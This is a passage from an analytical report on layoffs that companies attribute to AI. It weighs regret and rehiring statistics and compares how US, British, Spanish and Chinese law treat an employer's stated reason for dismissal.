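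Ma goes further and argues that layoffs reduce what companies gain from AI. He and his colleagues found that employees felt worse about AI after such layoffs, and that productivity was higher at companies whose employees felt better about it. Managers' optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. Ma concludes that employees' resistance offsets the expected gains. The project covers more than 3,200 companies, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

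The evidence that layoffs changed employees' attitudes is stronger than the evidence that those attitudes affect productivity. The researchers looked at how attitudes changed around the time of the layoffs, but the link to productivity is only an association. Bad management, for example, could make employees both dislike their company's AI and produce less. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), which covers a separate analysis of Glassdoor reviews, cautions that the reviews don't represent the whole workforce because people choose whether to post them. A better test would compare productivity at similar companies before and after they made AI layoffs. Ma's summary in Fortune doesn't report such a comparison, or how much a layoff reduces productivity.

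Ma told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, in an interview the Miami Herald republished, that he expects AI to cause massive layoffs within five to ten years as it becomes cheaper. But he objects to companies making their employees afraid of a tool they need them to use.

### Where the regret figures come from

Forrester claimed in its predictions for 2026 that 55% of companies that had cut staff for automation regretted it, according to ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring*. The number probably comes from a survey that Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, commissioned in February and March 2025. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports that 39% of 1,163 senior leaders had made employees redundant because they deployed AI. Of those, 55% admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies.

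That is about 250 people, or 21% of everyone surveyed. A "wrong decision" could mean that the company should have kept everyone, that it dismissed the wrong people, or that it handled the process badly. Orgvue asked about redundancies that resulted from deploying AI, so some of these companies presumably already had a working system when they cut staff. Their experience also dates from 2024 or early 2025, when AI was far weaker than in late 2026.

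The outplacement firm Careerminds conducted a newer survey of 600 human resources leaders, which CPA Practice Advisor reported under the headline *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026). Hoque and colleagues describe what appears to be the same survey, in which only 8.4% said that the restructuring had delivered as promised and that they would do the same again. The "nine in ten" seems to be everyone else, which would include people with mixed feelings. A leader who was happy with the result but would give staff more notice next time could easily fall into this group.

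A more useful figure is the 55% in this survey who said their layoffs were not worthwhile. The match with Orgvue's 55% seems to be a coincidence, because the questions and respondents were different. If this means that 45% of such layoffs succeeded, the success rate is below the 54% in the example but equal to the threshold for a company that can rehire cheaply. A gamble close to breaking even would produce about this much regret.

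Gadget Review's *The AI Boomerang* reports that one in three employers in the Careerminds survey spent more on restaffing than they had saved from the layoffs. The other two-thirds apparently did not, although their savings may not account for poorer service. Orgvue estimates that a company spends $1.27 for every $1 it saves from layoffs, once it counts severance, unemployment insurance and other overlooked costs. That ratio depends heavily on the period measured, because a company pays severance once and saves the salary every year.

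### Forecasts of rehiring

Three widely quoted figures about companies reversing AI layoffs are forecasts:

| Forecast | What it counts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, autumn 2025 | AI-attributed layoffs | Employers will quietly reverse half, offshore or at lower wages |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Companies that attributed job cuts to AI | By 2027, half will rehire for similar work under other job titles |
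| Gartner, September and October 2026 | Employees whom AI replaced | By 2029, employers will rehire 30%, often at higher cost |

The two Gartner forecasts are compatible, since half of all companies could each rehire a few people without bringing back close to half of the employees. Gartner (2026) made the February prediction about customer service, where few companies had cut jobs. TechSpot reports that only 20% of the 321 service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced headcount because of AI.

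In September, Gartner (2026) based its 30% forecast on the argument that companies would cut "too deep and too soon," lose knowledge and then have to compete for scarce workers. When Gartner (2026) repeated the forecast in October, one of its analysts, Caitlyn McDonough, complained that companies decide how many people to let go before they know what the work requires. This resembles Gownder's story of the chief executive who starts with a 20% cut. In its headline, Gartner predicted this outcome unless companies overhauled their workforce planning, and the same announcement promoted a Gartner framework for doing so.

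Forrester and Gartner disagree about pay. Forrester expects companies to give much of the work to lower-paid people "under the guise of AI," according to ITPro, while Gartner expects rehiring to cost more. Both could be right, because a company may have to pay more to win back an experienced engineer but less to staff a call center it has moved abroad.

### Rehiring that has already happened

Several surveys and one set of personnel records show that employers have refilled jobs, but they count different things:

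| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visier's records | Laid-off people who returned to the same employer | 5.3% of people |
| Robert Half's survey | Companies that rehired for roles they had eliminated | 29% of companies |
| Orgvue's 2026 research | Organizations that cut staff for promised AI savings and had to rehire | 32% of organizations |
| Careerminds' survey | Employers that rehired after AI-driven layoffs | About two-thirds of employers |

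Visier's figure is the only one based on records instead of managers' answers. It covers 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The rehire rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen, and Visier's researcher Andrea Derler said it was hard to tell why. The data run from 2018 to 2024 and count people who returned within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*. They therefore mostly predate the layoffs that employers have attributed to AI.

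The records also miss any job that went to someone new or moved abroad, so 5.3% is far too low as an estimate of reversals. It does show how rarely employers rehire the people they laid off. If employers reversed half of all AI-attributed layoffs by rehiring the same people, the rehire rate would be more than nine times Visier's.

The surveys have the opposite weakness. TechIntelPro's *Orgvue Research* (2026) gives the 32% as a share of organizations, so a company that cut 1,000 jobs and refilled three would count as much as one that refilled all 1,000. Block, with at least four rehires out of 4,000, would probably be in the 32%.

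Careerminds did ask employers what share of the cut roles they had refilled. Tilo (2026), in *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, reports that 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles. About 36% had hired back more than half of the people they laid off, according to PropertyCasualty360's *AI layoff regret is surging but will employees return* (2026). If all the employers had cut the same number of jobs, and those outside these two groups had rehired nobody, between 26% and 52% of the jobs would have been refilled, which puts Forrester's "half" near the top of the range.

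This is the best evidence so far that Forrester may turn out to be roughly right, but it is not strong. It comes from a firm that sells services to companies making layoffs, and its figure seems surprisingly high next to Visier's records, even allowing for jobs that went to other people. The layoffs also came before most of the AI-attributed cuts of 2026.

No one appears to have published an assessment of Forrester's forecast by early December 2026, but the press has treated it as fact. The headline of TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* presents the rehiring as already happening, but the article supports this with Forrester's forecast and the 55% regret figure. Checking the forecast would be difficult because an employer that reverses a layoff quietly, under another job title or in another country, has little reason to tell anyone. A researcher would need to compare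 the tasks of the people who left with those of later hires, including any at outside contractors.

An early cut can also pay off even if the AI never works, provided the company refills the job offshore. In the example, a failed cut leaves the company 95 worse off than if it had waited. If it then refills the job abroad for 60 a year instead of 100, it recovers that loss in about two and a half years and makes money after that. But the company could have moved the job abroad from the start without losing a year of work, so its profit would come from cheaper labor, not from betting on AI.

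## Must an employer show that AI replaced the job?

If a company attributes a layoff to AI and then refills the job abroad, the reason it gave its former employee turned out to be wrong and may have been false from the start. In the United States, this rarely has legal consequences unless the explanation misled investors or hid an unlawful reason such as discrimination. In Britain, Spain and China, the employer may have to defend its reason before a judge. None of these countries requires the employer to have a mature, vetted AI system, as Forrester's test does, though Spain comes fairly close.

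### American employees usually have no right to a true reason

Most American employees work "at will," so their employer can dismiss them for any lawful reason or for none. If a chief executive lays off 200 accountants and lies to them that software has taken over their work, the lie alone rarely gives them a legal claim. Union contracts and some individual contracts set stricter rules for dismissal.

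A false reason matters more when an employee suspects discrimination. She typically first presents facts that point to it, such as the company keeping younger people in the same job. The employer must then state a lawful reason but doesn't have to prove it, and she must prove that the reason is a cover for discrimination. If the company said AI had replaced her but advertised her job a month later, she has good evidence that the reason was false. She must still persuade the court that the real reason was her age, since a company might also lie to hide falling sales.

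A current lawsuit against Meta alleges an unlawful reason of this kind. Meta announced about 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, and in July a group of employees sued, alleging that internal AI tools had helped select who would go, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. Fortune (2026) reports that many of the 26 employees had taken parental or medical leave, which lowered their measured output. Meta says the claims lack merit. A judge refused to halt the layoffs but has not ruled on the merits. The case is about how Meta chose people, so even if the employees win, it may never establish whether AI took over anyone's work.

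### What a shareholder must prove

Shareholders have a better claim to a true explanation than laid-off workers do. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, prohibits false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Shareholders who sue under the rule must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important, that they relied on the statement when they traded, and that they lost money because of it. Courts usually presume reliance if the shares are widely traded.

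A company generally doesn't have to volunteer bad news, but it may not tell a misleading half-truth. King, Coleman and Janvier argue in *Operational AI Washing* (2026) that a company that attributes a layoff to AI makes the cause of the layoff a legal issue. If the company doesn't mention that it was running short of cash, shareholders can say the AI explanation misled them. King and colleagues work for a law firm that advises companies on this risk, so they have some reason to emphasize it.

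The Supreme Court's decision in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case about statements to shareholders before a merger vote, limits the argument. The court held that directors can be liable for misstating their reasons, but only if the statement also misleads about its subject. Suppose a company says that AI lets it process claims with half the staff, but it made the cut because a lender demanded savings. If the claim about AI is true, the hidden motive alone would probably not make the company liable under that rule. If the AI can't process the claims, the company has misled investors about both its motive and its software.

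Intent is the hardest part to prove. Before shareholders can demand internal documents, their complaint must contain facts that make deception at least as plausible as an innocent explanation. King and colleagues expect shareholders to look for executives who sold shares around the time of the layoffs, board minutes that never mention AI, and accounts that show no spending on it.

The spending test could easily mislead. A company may be able to replace some customer service work with a cheap subscription that hardly appears in its accounts. A company that builds data centers spends billions on AI whether or not the AI does any of its former employees' work. Minutes from the meeting that approved the layoffs would be much better evidence.

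Shareholders must also show that the statement affected the share price. This is difficult if the price barely moved, as was the case on average in the AI layoffs that Ma and his colleagues studied. Shareholders can argue instead that the statement kept the price from falling. In the earlier valuation example, someone would have lost 13% by buying shares while investors believed the company had become more efficient and holding them until it was clear that demand was falling.

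### "AI does this work" and "AI will do this work"

American law protects many predictions from shareholder lawsuits, even when they turn out badly wrong. The protection applies if the company identifies the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, the shareholder has to prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false.

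| What the company tells investors | Likely treatment in a shareholder lawsuit |
|---|---|
| "AI now handles these claims." | A statement of present fact, with no protection if it is false |
| "We expect AI to handle these claims next year, but the pilot may fail." | A protected forecast if the warning is specific and honest |
| "We expect AI to handle these claims next year." | A protected forecast unless the speaker knew it was false |
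| "We cut these jobs because we expect AI to do the work." | The forecast may have protection, but the stated reason is a present fact |

Procter & Gamble's target for 2030 is a forecast. Benioff's statement that AI was holding about half of Salesforce's conversations with customers was a factual claim that someone could check against the company's logs.

This distinction favors the companies Gownder described. An employer with no working system can truthfully say that it *expects* AI to take over the work, and a shareholder will find it very hard to prove that its executives didn't believe that. An employer whose system is already running takes a greater legal risk when it describes what the system does. But a warning doesn't protect a company that already knows its pilot has failed, because describing a known failure as a possibility can itself mislead.

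The protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act against a forecast it considers fraudulent.

### Few cases are about layoffs

So far, regulators have mostly pursued false claims about products. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. Three months later the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruiting startup, with making false claims about its AI and its customers.

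A 2025 case came closer to layoffs. Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering technology to restaurants, had claimed that its AI eliminated the need for people to take orders, but people abroad were handling the vast majority of them. Presto settled with the SEC that January, King and colleagues report. In April, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, a startup founder, with claiming that AI processed transactions that human contractors were completing by hand. In both cases the authorities could disprove the claim by finding the people who did the work, but an executive's reason for a layoff is much harder to disprove.

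Shareholder lawsuits over AI claims rose from seven in 2023 to 15 in 2024, with 14 more in the first nine months of 2025, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Most were presumably about products or profits. King and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, no federal court had decisively ruled on whether a company is liable for citing AI to disguise the reason for a layoff.

Shareholders sued Klarna in December 2025, three months after its shares began trading, for allegedly understating the risk of losses on its loans. They did not sue over its claims about AI, although the company had publicly credited AI for its shrinking staff and later admitted that it had gone too far. Loan losses probably made a simpler case, because they appear in the accounts and directly affect profit.

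### What the disclosure bills would require

Lawmakers have mostly tried to get employers to report AI's role in layoffs, not to justify it. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require public companies and federal agencies to report, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, how many people they had laid off largely because of AI, according to CIO Dive. The Labor Department would publish the results, according to Warner's office (2025).

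Three House members introduced a version in June 2026. It was still a proposal on December 3, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Clarity Act would rely on the employer's word, as Challenger's count does. A federal report would still be somewhat more reliable than a press release, because knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime. But "largely" is so vague that a company that cut 300 jobs because of AI, weak sales and a merger could honestly report 300 or none.

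Two states have gone further than New York's question about automation on its layoff form:

| State | When the employer must mention AI | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| California | AI or other automation replacing jobs caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" | How many jobs, which ones and where; the tasks that "will be automated"; the type of AI |
| Connecticut, since October 2026 | The layoff is subject to federal notice rules | Whether it is "related to" the employer's use of AI or another technological change |

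The California wording comes from CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which reproduces the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30. The Connecticut wording comes from the law firm Paul Hastings. Giella reports that California's law takes effect in July 2027, but the amended sections give no starting date and California laws normally take effect on January 1, so a cautious employer would prepare for the earlier date.

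California's requirement to name the tasks and the type of AI makes a vague answer harder. An employer that has only a budget target would struggle to fill in that part of the notice. It could avoid the problem by deciding that AI was not a "substantial" cause. The law adds no separate penalty for getting the cause wrong. The Littler law firm notes that the existing penalties are unchanged, and the civil penalty for giving no notice is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 over the 60-day notice period. (An employer that gives no notice may also owe back pay.)

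It is unclear whether California's rule covers layoffs made in anticipation of AI. The employer must list tasks that "will be automated," which suggests that the AI need not be working yet. But the rule applies only if a system "replacing or automating" jobs caused the layoff, and an employer could argue that a pilot isn't replacing anyone. Layoffs made to pay for AI seem to fall outside the rule, because the system's cost, rather than automation, caused them.

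Earlier drafts of the California bill would have required employers to give 90 days' notice, let affected workers bid first for other jobs at the company, and give a separate notice when they stopped hiring for a position because of AI. The final law only requires the state to study the effects on hiring and report by January 2028. The payroll data suggest that dropping the hiring notice was a significant omission, because any effect on young workers came mainly from hiring.

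New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to estimate each year how many jobs they had eliminated, added or left unfilled because of AI, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide whether to sign it. A critic quoted by the National Law Review would rather have the state get information on AI use from AI developers. Developers can see which tasks customers give their software, but not whether those customers have laid anyone off.

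### Britain asks what the employer expected

In Britain, an employee who has served long enough can claim unfair dismissal, and the employer must then show its main reason for dismissing them. Redundancy is a lawful reason. Under section 139 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee is redundant if they are dismissed mainly because the business's requirements for employees to do a particular kind of work "have ceased or diminished or are expected to cease or diminish."

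The words "are expected to" cover job cuts made before the need for employees has fallen. The employer must show that it genuinely expected to need fewer employees for the work, but it doesn't have to show that the AI works. Tribunals rarely ask whether the business decision was wise, so an employer can have a good defense even if its forecast was bad. It still needs evidence for the forecast, such as pilot results or a timetable for introducing the system.

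The test also depends on the employer's need for employees, not the amount of work. An insurer with more claims than ever can still make its claims staff redundant if software will process the claims. Tribunals have accepted redundancy where an employer decided to spread the same work among fewer people, so a cut to fund AI could also qualify.

Refilling the job can undermine the employer's case, depending on where the new workers are. If the company hires lower-paid people to do the same work at the same office, it still needs as many employees there. If it moves the work to India, it needs fewer employees at the British office, and the dismissal may be a genuine redundancy even though the employer attributed it to AI. Australian law similarly treats a job as redundant only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do it, which is why the Commonwealth Bank had to concede that its 45 call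 center roles were not redundant.

A redundancy can still be unfair if the employer chose people unreasonably or failed to consult them. An employer that plans to dismiss 20 or more people at one establishment within 90 days must consult their representatives and give them the reasons in writing. An employer that cites an AI system when the real problem is falling sales takes a risk here, because the representatives can't propose sensible alternatives to a problem they don't know about.

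### Spain asks what has changed

Spanish law allows dismissals for technical causes, which under Article 51 of the Workers' Statute include changes in the means or instruments of production. The employer must prove the facts stated in its dismissal letter and can't switch to another reason in court. Judges then consider whether the change is real and whether the dismissals are a reasonable response to it.

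The article expressly includes "current or expected" losses among economic causes, but for technical causes it refers only to changes that occur. An employer that dismisses people because of an AI system it has not yet introduced therefore has a weaker argument than it would in Britain.

In September 2019 a labor court in Las Palmas, Spain, went further and declared a dismissal unfair even though the software that replaced the employee worked. The company had given an administrative employee's tasks to software robots, programs that carry out routine office work, and cited technical grounds for the dismissal. The judge held that automating work merely to cut costs and become more competitive would sacrifice the employee's right to work for the employer's freedom of enterprise.

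The ruling is hard to reconcile with a statute that lists new instruments of production as a valid cause. It is also a first-instance decision, so it does not bind other courts. But it shows that an employer in Spain can lose even after proving everything that Forrester's analysts ask about.

A dismissal with a valid cause costs the employer 20 days' pay per year of service, and an unfair one costs 33 days if the employer doesn't take the employee back. For someone with ten years' service, the difference is 130 days' pay.

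### In China, replacement by AI was not a sufficient reason

A Chinese employer generally has to prove the facts behind a dismissal. One permitted ground is that a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to continue the contract and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou considered whether replacing a worker with AI counts as such a change.

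The employee, identified by the court only as Zhou, supervised quality at a technology company and checked the answers of AI models. The company automated part of his work and offered him another post that cut his monthly pay by 40%, from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). An arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful. CGTN (2026) reports that the company sued and lost in the district court and on appeal.

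The appeal court found that the company's grounds did not fall under "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties," as quoted in OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). It also found that continuing the contract had not become impossible. Caixin Global (2026) describes a similar case in Beijing, where AI had replaced the manual data work of an employee named Liu. The reasoning in that case was that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so the change was foreseeable.

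Neither employee won by showing that the AI didn't work. On this reasoning, a company could prove that its system does the job perfectly and still lose, because it chose to make the change. A Chinese employer with both new software and falling sales therefore has a legal reason to stress the sales, whereas American executives have an incentive to stress the AI when they talk to investors.

Headlines that Chinese companies can't fire people to replace them with AI are too broad. The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case as a "typical case," which guides other judges but does not bind them. Zhou was also dismissed individually, and Article 41 of China's Labor Contract Law has separate rules for laying off 20 or more people. It permits such layoffs for reasons including "major technological innovation" if the company still needs to cut staff after changing employees' contracts.

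### Fifty dismissals for a pilot

Suppose a listed insurer with 400 employees at one site dismisses 50 of its 120 claims staff. Its AI is still in a pilot, but managers sincerely expect it to settle most simple claims within six months.

| Country | What the insurer must show about its reason | Is the pilot enough? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually nothing | Yes |
| Britain | That it genuinely expected to need fewer claims staff | Probably, with evidence behind the forecast |
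| Spain | That a technical change justifies the dismissals | Probably not |
| China | That a ground in Article 41 applies and changing contracts was not enough | Probably not |

In the United States, the insurer might not have to give notice. Federal rules cover a layoff of this size only if it affects at least a third of the site's full-time employees, and the insurer's 50 layoffs would affect 12.5% of its 400. Connecticut's AI question depends on the federal notice, so it wouldn't apply either. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, describes New York's thresholds as 25 people who make up a third of the site or 250 people in total, and the insurer meets neither. The insurer would have to decide whether to report the pilot only if the site were in California, which requires notice for 50 layoffs at a site with 75 or more employees.

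If the company told investors that AI "now settles" the claims, it would be making a false statement of fact. A shareholder would have almost no case if the company instead said it expected AI to settle them within six months and warned that the pilot might fail.

In Britain, the insurer would have to start consulting at least 30 days before the first dismissal. If the AI then failed, the dismissals wouldn't become unfair, but advertising the same jobs a few weeks later would cast doubt on what managers had really expected.

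In Spain, 50 dismissals at a company of this size count as a collective dismissal, which requires consultation and a technical report on the cause. A report on a pilot would describe a change that hasn't happened yet. If the employees each had ten years' service and earned €36,500 a year, or €100 a day, losing the case would cost the insurer another €650,000 even if it didn't have to take anyone back. Waiting six months for the system to work would strengthen the insurer's case considerably, although the Las Palmas judge might still have ruled against it.

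In China, the insurer would have to explain the situation to the union or all its staff 30 days in advance and report its layoff plan to the labor authorities. A pilot is weak evidence of "major technological innovation." The insurer would also have to show that it had first tried changing contracts, for example by moving people to other work. If it lost, employees could ask for their jobs back or for twice the normal severance. After ten years' service, that would usually be 20 months' pay instead of ten.

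Now suppose the insurer's sales had been falling for a year and the pilot was only an excuse. American employees would still have no claim, though shareholders might. In Britain the dismissals could still be redundancies, because the insurer needed fewer people, but the false reason would undermine the consultation. In Spain, three consecutive quarters of lower sales than a year earlier can justify dismissals on economic grounds, but the insurer could not rely on that decline in court if its dismissal letters had mentioned only AI.
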